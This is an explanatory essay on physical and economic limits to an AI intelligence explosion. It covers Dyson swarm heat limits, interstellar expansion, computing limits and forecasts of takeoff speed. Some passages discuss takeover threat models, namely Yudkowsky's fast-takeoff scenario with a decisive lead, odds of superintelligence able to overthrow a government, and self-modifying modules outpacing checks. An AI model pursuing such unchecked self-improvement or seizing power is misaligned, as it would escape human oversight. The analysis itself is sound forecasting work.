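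The LessWrong post considers collectors in orbit, but argues that a project with orbiting power stations, energy beams, launch routes and huge radiators is no longer a swarm of replicators consuming a planet. It reaches the same conclusion by considering the materials replicators would need. Rocky planets are mostly iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, while the outer layers of icy moons are mostly hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and a replicator cannot freely substitute one element for another. Even on a single planet, a replicator that needed iron might be in the middle of a wide plain of silica. Supplying it would take roads, trucks and factories, which would do much of the work the replicators were supposed to do.

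Some readers thought this criticized a plan that few people hold. One expected replicators to start the process, then build larger machines to do most of the digging and generate the power. Another suggested that replicators could carry designs for many environments, since the extra instructions would weigh almost nothing. The author doubted that anyone could build complicated molecules mainly from silicon and oxygen, but largely accepted that replicators would be one tool among several. The main remaining disagreement was about time. The author expected a Dyson swarm to take at least centuries and probably many millennia.

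The figure of 9 metres a year applies only to replicators with no collectors beyond the planet, so it does not support such a long wait. Waste heat is a better reason to expect one. One reader calculated that taking the Earth apart in less than a thousand years would require shedding megawatts of heat from every square metre of its surface. That would heat the surface to a few thousand kelvin, hot enough to melt or break down most materials. The author agreed that heat was the biggest problem for Mercury too.

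*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* applies this objection to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Near the end of the plan, the collectors would send a large share of the sun's output to Mercury. If Mercury received all of it, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate the energy away. Tantalum hafnium carbide has one of the highest melting points of any material, at around 4,000 K.

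Assuming that each joule used for lifting leaves another joule as heat, the surface temperature sets how fast the work can go.

| Highest surface temperature | Time to lift away all of Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years |
| 2,000 K (much of the rock melts) | 850 years |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 170 years |
| 4,000 K (the toughest materials melt) | 53 years |

If only a tenth of the energy goes into launching, as Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, the waste heat could make these times up to nine times longer. Their 31-year estimate is therefore too short for dismantling the whole planet from its surface.

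A swarm may not need the whole planet, though. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that half of Mercury's mass, spread over the entire sphere, would make collectors equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick. They thought the real collectors would probably be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. If the struts weighed little, the swarm would need only about a five-hundredth as much material. Lifting it would take about a three-hundredth of the energy, because a planet's first layers take more energy per kilogram to remove than the average. Within the heat limit, the machine could then lift enough material in about three years at 2,000 K, or 45 years at 1,000 K.

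Asteroids might be an even better source of material than Mercury. The asteroid belt has about 1/140 of Mercury's mass, but that is still several times what such a thin swarm would need. Asteroids also have far weaker gravity, and their material is already divided among many cold bodies that can each radiate heat separately. But sunlight there is roughly 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so the first collectors would grow more slowly unless the machine sent power from nearer the sun.

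*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* also considers storing the heat inside Mercury, which would not work for long because the sun's full output would melt the whole planet within hours. Another method is to spin Mercury by pushing on one side with sunlight. With the full power of a finished swarm, this could bring the equator to escape velocity in about 11 years, but the planet would probably bulge and split in two before then.

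Denain and Ho call Armstrong and Sandberg's work a striking example of exploratory engineering, which looks for detailed and plausible routes to a future technology. The only public study they could think of that adds explicit assumptions about AI is Binder's work on solar power. The estimates for a swarm come from a few simple models, none of which includes both the growth of the collectors and a detailed design for cooling. But they show that whether the timescale is decades or hundreds of thousands of years depends mainly on whether the machine can build collectors away from the planet, and much less on how fast its replicators copy themselves.

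Heat would be easier to manage once the swarm was complete. If the swarm radiated the sun's entire output outwards from a sphere at Mercury's distance, its outer surface would be at about 360 °C. Going from today's energy use to a full swarm would take two years if energy use doubled every 16 days. After that, the energy supply would barely grow, because doubling it again would require another star.

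### Expansion between the stars

Nothing can travel faster than light, so even a perfectly efficient expansion could reach only the stars inside a growing sphere. If the frontier moves at a speed v and each cubic light year contains n stars, the number of stars within reach after a time t is:

stars within reach = (4/3)π × n × v³ × t³

Resources can therefore grow no faster than the cube of time. A sphere's volume doubles when its radius grows by 26 per cent, so each doubling takes 26 per cent of the time that has already passed. After a century of expansion, the next doubling takes 26 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. Better replicators would not change this, because they would spend almost all of the time travelling.

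*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) considers a civilisation whose frontier moves outward at a tenth of the speed of light. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the sun, so the frontier would pass roughly 17,000 stars in 1,000 years. At nearly the speed of light, it would pass the same number in a century. The paper suggests that we may see no sign of alien civilisations because none can sustain exponential growth. Growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply a civilisation's resources by about 10^43 in 10,000 years, but the Milky Way has only about 250 billion stars.

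Even cubic growth would not last, because the Milky Way is a fairly thin disc. After the frontier reached its top and bottom, the number of stars reached would grow only with the square of time until the machine spread to other galaxies.

Energy would not prevent the machine from reaching other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a Dyson swarm would need about six hours to launch probes to every reachable galaxy, if each probe carried a 30-gram replicator and a fusion rocket to slow it down. With a 500-tonne replicator instead, the launches would take about 11,400 years.

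The probes could never reach most galaxies, because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away too quickly. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could eventually reach about 116 million galaxies. At 80 per cent of the speed of light they could reach about 760 million, and at 99 per cent about 4.1 billion.

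## How fast, how efficient and how large can a computer be?

How much thinking the machine could do with the energy it collected would depend on its computers. Physics sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off when it erases information, and a maximum on how fast its parts can switch. The speed of light limits how large a computer can be and still keep its parts in sync.

### Why erasing information costs energy

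In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that must become heat when a computer erases one bit:

minimum heat = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why erasing a bit produces heat. Under the basic laws of physics, two different situations never become identical. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell is now the same in both cases, so the difference between them must be somewhere else. If the old bit is in another cell, the computer has only moved it. Otherwise, the difference has gone into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

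Some logic operations erase information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1 and erases nothing, because the output always determines the input.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, but on Earth the energy used for refrigeration would cancel the saving. At 3 K, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at 300 K. Even a perfect refrigerator would then use 99 joules to move each joule of heat from 3 K to surroundings at 300 K, so the total would be the same as at 300 K. Cooling saves energy only where the machine can release its heat straight into cold surroundings, such as deep space.

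### How far are current chips from the limit?

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects figures for CMOS chips, the kind used in almost all computers. The last column compares each figure with the Landauer limit for one bit.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^−16 to 10^−13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
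| Sending a bit across the chip | 6 × 10^−13 | 200 million |
| Fetching a bit from main memory | about 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |

Moving a bit usually takes more energy than calculating with it, because the chip has to charge a wire. That energy rises with the length of the wire and the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce it by a factor of 49. In theory, transistors can still switch at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage they would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving.

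Ho and colleagues estimated that the best possible CMOS chip would do about 200 times as many operations per joule as the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, give or take a factor of about five. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), chips would reach that efficiency in about 16 years if they kept improving at the historical pace.

A machine with nanotechnology could exceed the 200-fold estimate, which excludes engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. Davidson and colleagues compared chips with the Landauer limit directly. They assumed that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, which left room for a three-million-fold improvement. At the historical pace, that would take 44 years.

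This is probably too generous for ordinary logic. Ho and colleagues think that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, because thermal noise would otherwise flip it too often. If the chip loses all that energy at every switch, the possible improvement falls to between 30,000-fold and 300,000-fold.

### Computing without erasing

A computer that erased nothing would avoid the minimum heat that Landauer's principle sets for erasing each bit. This would matter a great deal to a machine built from tiny parts, since Freitas found that the heat from computing often dominates a nanorobot's power needs.

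Reversible computing replaces gates that lose information with gates that keep it. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Running the gate again restores the original three bits.

A long program would soon fill its memory with leftover bits. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed how to clear them without erasing anything. The computer works out the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns the working memory to its starting state. This roughly doubles the running time and requires extra memory for intermediate results, although Bennett later found ways to keep that memory small. Each step draws energy from a store such as a battery and returns most of it afterwards.

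Reversible computers would still give off some heat, for several reasons:

- **Errors.** Correcting an error turns several possible wrong states into one right state, which is a kind of erasure. The cost can be tiny. A computer doing 10^25 operations a second would give off at least 29 kilowatts if every operation erased a bit. If it erased a bit only to correct an error, and made one error in a billion operations, the minimum would be 29 microwatts.
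- **Contact with the outside world.** Sandberg points out that a machine cannot run the world backwards to clear what its sensors have recorded, so it must either keep those records or erase them. At the Landauer limit, erasing a trillion bits a second would take only three billionths of a watt.
- **Communication.** Sending a bit through a noisy channel takes an amount of energy that rises with the noise. The receiver can recover part of it, but Sandberg expects this to be an important source of heat in dense, busy machines.
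- **Speed.** Circuits lose less energy when they change state gradually.

The loss of speed is probably the biggest drawback. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg assumes that heat output falls with the square of speed, so a processor at half speed gives off a quarter of the heat. With the same cooling, the machine could run four times as many processors and do twice as much computing in total. But any series of steps that must run one after another would take twice as long. At 3 per cent of full speed, as in Sandberg's cooling example, the machine could do about 32 times as much computing, but each such series would take 32 times as long.

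Engineers had built reversible circuits by 2000, and Lloyd reports that they gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. Ho and colleagues left reversible circuits out of their estimate because using them would require substantially redesigning today's devices. A machine that could redesign all its hardware would have less reason to avoid them.

### How fast can a part switch?

Quantum mechanics also limits speed, even in a computer that gives off no heat. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with average energy E, measured above its lowest possible energy, needs a minimum time to change into a completely different state:

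t ≥ h / 4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^−34 joule seconds. "Completely different" means that a measurement could always tell the two states apart.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels, each oscillating at a rate proportional to its energy. Let p_n be the weight of the level with energy E_n, and let x_n = 2πE_n t/h be the angle through which that level has turned after time t.

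1. The new state is completely different from the old one only when the oscillations cancel out. Two sums must then be zero: the sum of p_n cos x_n and the sum of p_n sin x_n.
2. For any x that is zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).
3. Applying this to every level and adding up the results gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which rearranges to t ≥ h/4E.

If every logic operation needs such a change, a computer can do at most 4E/h operations a second, or about 6 × 10^33 for each joule it contains. It doesn't have to use up this energy to do them.

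Each part of a molecular machine can hold only a little energy before its chemical bonds break. A part that switches 10^15 times a second must hold at least 1.7 × 10^−19 joules, more than a quarter of the energy of a bond in diamond. Switching ten times faster would require nearly three times the bond's energy. Sandberg therefore puts the limit for molecular computers at about 10^15 switches a second, which is about 500,000 times the H100's clock rate of 1.83 billion ticks a second.

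Most proposed designs would be much slower than this. Drexler's mechanical computer would switch in about a nanosecond, because its signals would travel at the speed of sound in diamond. Sandberg cites a design that might switch in about a picosecond (a thousandth of a nanosecond) using quantum dots, which are tiny structures that trap single electrons.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated the limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, if all its mass became useful energy. By E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. It could store about 2 × 10^31 bits.

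The computer would also be at about 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting errors would be almost as hard as containing the computer. It could get rid of the heat from error correction only if it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, 4 × 10^26 watts would have to flow through it, slightly more than the sun's output.

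Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant to a machine that builds with atoms. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and switched 10^15 times a second, the total would be 10^40 operations a second, far below the theoretical limit of 5.4 × 10^50.

Heat would stop the machine well before it reached that speed. If each of those operations erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs. To give off only one kilowatt, it could erase no more than one bit for every 3 × 10^16 operations. Only an almost perfectly reversible computer could therefore approach the speed limit for ordinary matter.

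### Does the quantum limit really apply to computing?

The theorem is not in doubt, but physicists disagree about what it implies for computers. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a way for a quantum computer to do many operations without passing through many completely different states.

Jordan's computer starts as a wide wave spread over many positions at once in a long row, where each position stands for a stage of the program. The row has steps that do nothing at both ends. As the wave moves along the row, the computer carries out every operation, but the wave is so wide that each state overlaps heavily with the one before. The computer so goes through only about three completely different states, however long the program is. In a worked example, it has at least an 88 per cent chance of finishing every operation.

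The ratio of speed to energy can therefore be arbitrarily high, but speed itself is still limited if the forces between the parts have a fixed strength. Nobody knows whether the design could work with noise. Jordan expects speed to be limited by how densely a computer can pack its bits and how fast signals travel between them. With bits 0.2 nanometres apart and signals at the speed of light, an operation on two neighbours would take at least 7 × 10^−19 seconds. That is over 1,000 times shorter than the limit from chemical bonds, so the objection makes little difference to a molecular computer.

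The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* discusses both Lloyd's argument and Jordan's objection. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* takes nearly the opposite view to Jordan's, suggesting that a system's energy be treated as exactly the rate at which it computes. This interpretation is partly a matter of definition, because it counts every low-level physical change as computing, whether or not the change helps solve a problem.

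Other results suggest that real computers would fall short of Lloyd's figure. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) notes that quantum computers reach the Margolus–Levitin limit if E includes only the energy of the interactions that carry out the logic, but that ordinary electronics moves millions of electrons for each operation. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system can never reach the limit exactly if noise gives it some chance of being in each of its possible states. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's maximum a thousandfold for parallel work and a billionfold for serial work.

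### How much can it remember?

A region of space can hold only so much information, because quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from distinguishing states that are too similar. The Bekenstein bound gives the maximum for a region of radius R containing energy E:

bits ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. The bound is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. For a one-kilogram, one-litre ball, it is 1.6 × 10^42 bits, almost a hundred billion times as much as Lloyd's computer could store.

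Only a black hole reaches the bound. A one-kilogram black hole would be far smaller than a proton and could hold 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes, which a data centre can already store. Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. Whether anyone could program it or read the answer depends on physics that nobody has worked out.

Drexler estimates that molecular memory would need about ten atoms per bit, which gives 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre, so 10^23 bits would fit into 20 cubic centimetres. But Lloyd points out that reading and writing so much memory would be slow. Copying 10^23 bits through a single channel carrying 10^12 bits a second would take more than 3,000 years. A billion such channels would do it in under two minutes. If a successor had to inherit its predecessor's memories, the number of channels would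 set a minimum generation time, however quickly assemblers built the hardware.

### How large can one mind be?

Latency, the delay before a signal from one part of a system reaches another, limits the size of a fast computer. Light takes 2R/c seconds to cross a ball of radius R, where c is the speed of light. If every part must receive a signal from every other part before the next step, no step can be shorter than that. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a planet-sized machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, so the machine can complete at most about 25 such steps a second.

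A machine whose steps take a nanosecond can be at most 30 centimetres across, or 15 if signals have to cross it and return within one step. If its steps take a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), about the limit for molecules, it can be only 0.3 microns across, which is smaller than most bacteria.

The same constraint applies to the brain, whose signals are much slower. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take around a millisecond to cross ten centimetres. Sandberg says the mind as a whole acts over hundreds of milliseconds. If its signals travelled at the speed of light, a mind working at human speed could stretch over about 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it down, and a faster mind would have to be proportionally smaller.

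| Speed compared with a human mind | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| the same | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times as fast | 30 km |
| a million times as fast | 30 m |
| a billion times as fast | 3 cm |

A ball 30 metres across could hold about ten million human brains, so latency would not prevent a very large mind from thinking a million times faster than a person. Each further tenfold increase in speed would cut the available volume a thousandfold.

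### One slow mind or many fast ones?

A bigger machine can still use fast parts if it does not synchronize them all. Sandberg proposes a hierarchy in which small modules work quickly by themselves, groups of modules exchange results less often, and the whole machine makes decisions slowly. Similarly, low-level systems in the brain react to events before a person is aware of them.

Sandberg sketched one such machine, called Zeus, as a diamond-like ball with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the largest that diamond could support against its own gravity. It would contain 5 × 10^37 modules, each about 0.3 millimetres wide and taking picosecond steps. The modules would form a shell only 1,350 metres thick, and the connections between them would fill the interior, because the space needed for wiring grows faster than the number of modules. Doubling the radius allows eight times as many modules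 and long connections, but each connection is also twice as long, so the wiring needs 16 times the space.

It is unclear whether Zeus would be one mind. Sandberg conjectures that it could be, because people experience their minds as unified despite delays inside their brains, and still do after surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves.

But relative to the speed of its parts, Zeus would have much longer delays than a brain. A signal crosses the brain in roughly the time a neuron takes to act. In Zeus, a signal would take 0.03 seconds to travel one radius, and a module would take 30 billion steps in that time. If each step took a hundredth of a second, about as long as the fastest neurons take between signals, 30 billion steps would take almost ten years. Modules that did so much thinking between messages could reach different conclusions and perhaps develop different goals,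 in which case Zeus might resemble a civilisation more than a person.

This difference would matter for self-improvement because a module could redesign itself many times before information about the first change reached the rest of the machine. Other modules therefore could not check each new version before it started work. The machine could make its modules wait for approval, but their generation time would then depend on the slower speed of the machine as a whole.

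### How much room is left?

In the estimates given earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allowed 13 orders of magnitude for software and 24 in total, or 33 with the sun's whole output. The current version of their note gives about 12 for software, which lowers the totals to 23 and 32.

| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | human learning, plus guesses about how to improve on it |
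| Chip technology | about 6 | distance from current chips to the Landauer limit |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | more solar power, and a larger share of it for AI |
| Chip production, using all the sun's output | 9 more | the sun's output compared with the sunlight reaching Earth |

The production estimates have the firmest basis, since astronomers know how much energy the sun gives off. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025. They assumed that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives 300,000, or slightly more than five orders of magnitude. The 3,000-fold increase is optimistic, because it would require capturing roughly half the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Covering all the land with present solar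 cells would increase the supply 300-fold, which would reduce the estimate to about 4.5 orders of magnitude.

The figure for chips is the ratio of 3 × 10^19 to 10^13 operations per joule, rounded down. It could be 10 to 100 times too high if bits need a safety margin against heat, or too low if reversible computing works well.

The software figure is much less well supported. Its first five orders of magnitude are the gap between GPT-6 and human learning, and the rest depends on finding ways to learn more efficiently than people do. Davidson and Houlden guessed, for example, that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, and that a better learning algorithm than the brain's could add another factor of 3 to 30. Multiplying all their guesses gave 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. They lowered the 12 to 10 because 12 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains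 twice. Adding the five for matching human learning gives a range of 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

In an online discussion, one reader asked why better data could not make learning three million times as efficient, rather than 300 times, since the known laws of physics hardly restrict the answer. The reader also worried that a detailed model would make such guesses look like evidence. Davidson replied that some of the numbers were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and that these were particularly untrustworthy but still contained some information. Davidson also agreed that the true uncertainty was probably wider than the model showed.

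The reader's criticism seems right about the upper end. A given computer can run only a finite number of programs, so one of them must be the best, but knowing that does not help anyone estimate how good it is. The lower end has better support, because the brain shows that very efficient learning is possible.

### Which of these limits would slow the machine down?

Most of these figures, including Lloyd's computer, the Bekenstein bound and the 32 orders of magnitude, are upper limits, but a limit can slow progress long before the machine reaches it. Software progress keeps accelerating only while the returns to research exceed 1. Davidson's rough assumption is that these returns fall by the same amount with each order of magnitude of improvement and reach zero at the limit. If they start at 1.7 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, they drop below 1 after about four, and progress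 stops accelerating with six still to go. In the simplest model of a plateau, by contrast, a limit hardly matters until the last few doublings. Nobody has enough evidence to choose between these assumptions.

The Landauer limit can cap the machine's rate of research as well as its eventual efficiency. A conventional computer with a fixed power supply can erase only so many bits a second. Once it reached that limit, the machine could speed up its research only by finding better algorithms, switching to reversible logic or getting more power.

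Switching speed directly affects the generation time because it limits how quickly a chain of serial steps can run. A chain of 10^18 steps would take 17 years at one step per tick of the H100's clock, but 17 minutes at the molecular limit. The real improvement would be smaller, because a signal can pass through several transistors in a row during each tick of a chip's clock.

Latency also sets a minimum time for training a successor, which gets longer as the computer grows. Suppose training takes a million rounds of adjustment, and each round must combine results from every part of the computer. The signals alone would take about 0.03 seconds in a computer 10 metres across and 11 hours in one the size of a planet. In a swarm of computers around the sun at the Earth's distance, where Sandberg puts the average delay at 660 seconds, they would take 21 years. The machine would do better to train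 its successor in a compact computer, as long as it could keep that computer cool, and use the rest of the swarm for experiments that can run separately.

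## How fast do forecasters think it would go, and why do they disagree?

Physics allows a huge range of speeds, and forecasters disagree about where in that range the machine would fall. Older forecasts cover the whole advance from human-level AI to nanotechnology. Most of the recent ones cover only software, and estimate how soon AI will take over AI research and how much faster progress would then be.

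### One machine or a whole economy?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question online with the economist Robin Hanson, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden burst in which an AI improves itself far beyond everything around it. Yudkowsky thought this was likely to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and that the AI would probably develop molecular nanotechnology along the way. It might order custom proteins over the internet and wait 72 hours for each delivery. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a range of a few hours to a few years for this kind of takeoff, depending on where the measurement starts.

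Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which sustains itself if each splitting atom causes more than one other to split. His 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks to human evolution for evidence that the returns on intelligence are high enough to sustain such a process. Human brains are three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years, so the benefits of extra intelligence apparently kept outweighing its drawbacks. That is some evidence against steeply falling returns between ape and human. But it is weak evidence about speed, because evolution took millions of years, and nobody knows whether the returns stay as good above the human level.

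Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that the outcome of building a superintelligence is much easier to predict than the date or the route, and they do not give a timetable.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which secretly uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In the 1960s his team developed the mouse and a working hypertext system, and planned to use such tools to build better ones. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. This is a strong objection to the idea that a small team could take over the world, but it is weaker against a machine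 with a billion minds, which might be a large enough community by itself if its minds differed enough.

Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy instead. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth became about 250 times faster with the move to farming and about 60 times faster again with the move to industry. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

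Two past transitions are very little to extrapolate from, but there is also an economic argument, which IEET's *Next Big Thing* quotes in a discussion of Hanson's warnings. Once machines can do almost everything people can, their number can grow as fast as the economy needs, and simple models then allow a doubling time of a month, a week or even less.

Hanson's forecast is slower than Yudkowsky's, but still fast. An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Energy use on Earth can double only about ten more times, so such an economy would reach that limit in about ten months if its energy use grew at the same rate. The two mainly disagreed about whether one machine would get far ahead of everyone else.

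Nanotechnology could make that more likely. In *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008), one of the posts in the debate, Yudkowsky points out that someone like Engelbart has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and cannot improve either. A group that made its own chips and solar cells in molecular factories could use every improvement immediately. Hanson replied that nanotechnology is no general reason to expect a boom in local production. According to *Seq Rerun Whither Manufacturing*, a summary of Hanson's post, the best place to make something would still depend on a trade-off between the advantages and disadvantages of scale.

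Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect nanotechnology to arrive gradually. A machine can be partly self-replicating, making 50, 90 or 99 per cent of its own parts. If a factory can make everything except one computer chip, and the world supplies 1,000 of those chips a day, there can be only 1,000 new factories a day, however fast each one works. By the time one country had complete replicators, others would probably have nearly complete ones.

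Even complete replicators would not give their owner control of the world, because somebody would still have to design what they build. Yudkowsky thought Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* was properly cautious about everything except debugging. Drexler assumed that a faulty part fails immediately, visibly and without side effects, which is rarely true of software.

Designers who think very fast would shorten that work. In the post's most extreme scenario, nanotechnology already exists when one team creates computer copies of human researchers that think 10,000 times faster than people. In the first hour, the copies do more than a year of thinking and use it to reach 100,000 times human speed. In the second hour, they do 11 years of thinking and reach a million times human speed. Yudkowsky did not expect this scenario to happen, but used it to show how a one-day lead could become decisive.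 The scenario assumes that a year of thinking is enough for a tenfold speed-up and that no slow experiment delays them.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's ratio, which divides the effort going into improvement (he calls it optimization power) by recalcitrance, can describe both positions. Early on, most of the effort comes from people. Once the machine does nearly all the work itself, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I, and the outcome depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

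| Recalcitrance as I rises | Rate of improvement | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion to I | constant | a straight line |
| stays the same | proportional to I | exponential |
| falls in proportion to 1/I | proportional to I² | singular |

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. One of his reasons was that the machine might stay easy to improve for a while because it could use resources that already existed, for example by reading the whole internet or moving to a much larger computer.

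Developers have used up part of that reserve since 2014, because today's models learn from a large share of the internet before they can do any research. The framework's more basic weakness is that nobody can measure recalcitrance separately from the rate of improvement, so someone who sees slow progress can always conclude that recalcitrance was high. The ratio therefore helps state a forecast precisely, but it can't show which forecast is right. In its terms, Yudkowsky expects effort to rise much faster than recalcitrance, while Hanson thinks a lone team has a small share of the world's total effort.

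### How much progress in a single year?

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought put about a 60 per cent chance on an explosion driven by software alone packing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance on it packing in more than ten years of progress. These are judgements based on a model with very uncertain inputs. Davidson also accepted a wider range for the limits of software, which would make dramatic explosions more likely.

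Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In November 2026 Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast published by Patel (2026). Erdil mainly doubted that better AIs could use a fixed amount of computing and data so much more efficiently that they would make, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, because the evidence was too weak to justify more. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would take over AI research completely in 2027. After that, he expected progress to accelerate enough to remove present weaknesses, such as how much data AIs need to learn something.

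Other forecasts that month were closer to Kokotajlo's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, had recently abandoned a much longer timeline. On Patel's podcast, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave odds, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
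|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert, before 2029 |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance, without a slowdown, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | about a 20% chance of the explosion that Kokotajlo expects, and an even chance of full automation by 2040 |

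These are mostly forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, so they can't be compared directly with Forethought's odds, which assume that AI has already taken over AI research. If there were an even chance of that happening within three years, Erdil's 10 to 20 per cent would imply a 20 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion once it had happened. That is no lower than Forethought's 20 per cent chance of ten years of progress in one. Erdil's forecasts have also become shorter since a 2025 interview with Patel, in which Erdil and a colleague argued that human-level AI was about three decades away.

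Patel's view changed partly because AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Patel expects a similar leap in AI research because a laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and does not need a deep theory of why. Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas already available. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, a tireless and widely read AI could find them quickly. But the example benefits from hindsight, because a researcher in 2015 would also have had to test the combinations that failed.

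There is some direct evidence that AI already speeds up this work. The evaluation group METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. AI is best suited to well-defined tasks, so progress on other tasks may have sped up less. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. A reader who used AI at work every day objected that none of this matched his experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that the models' limited ability to learn on the job holds back their productivity.

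### What would run short first?

Anders Sandberg noticed at a workshop that some people were confident of a very fast takeoff and others of a slow one. He then asked an email list which of seven factors would limit the speed: economic growth, investment, experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth (how much data the parts can exchange each second) or the speed of light. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel respond to each factor in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011).

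| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | governments and companies would pay whatever it took once human-level AI existed |
| Experiments | a more intelligent experimenter would find quicker ones |
| Software complexity | the AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware | a shortage could slow the start, if every copy needed a supercomputer |
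| Bandwidth | researchers can divide the work into separate problems, and processors can speed up a lot before it matters |
| Speed of light | brain signals are so slow that electronics could run the same design 1,000 times faster |

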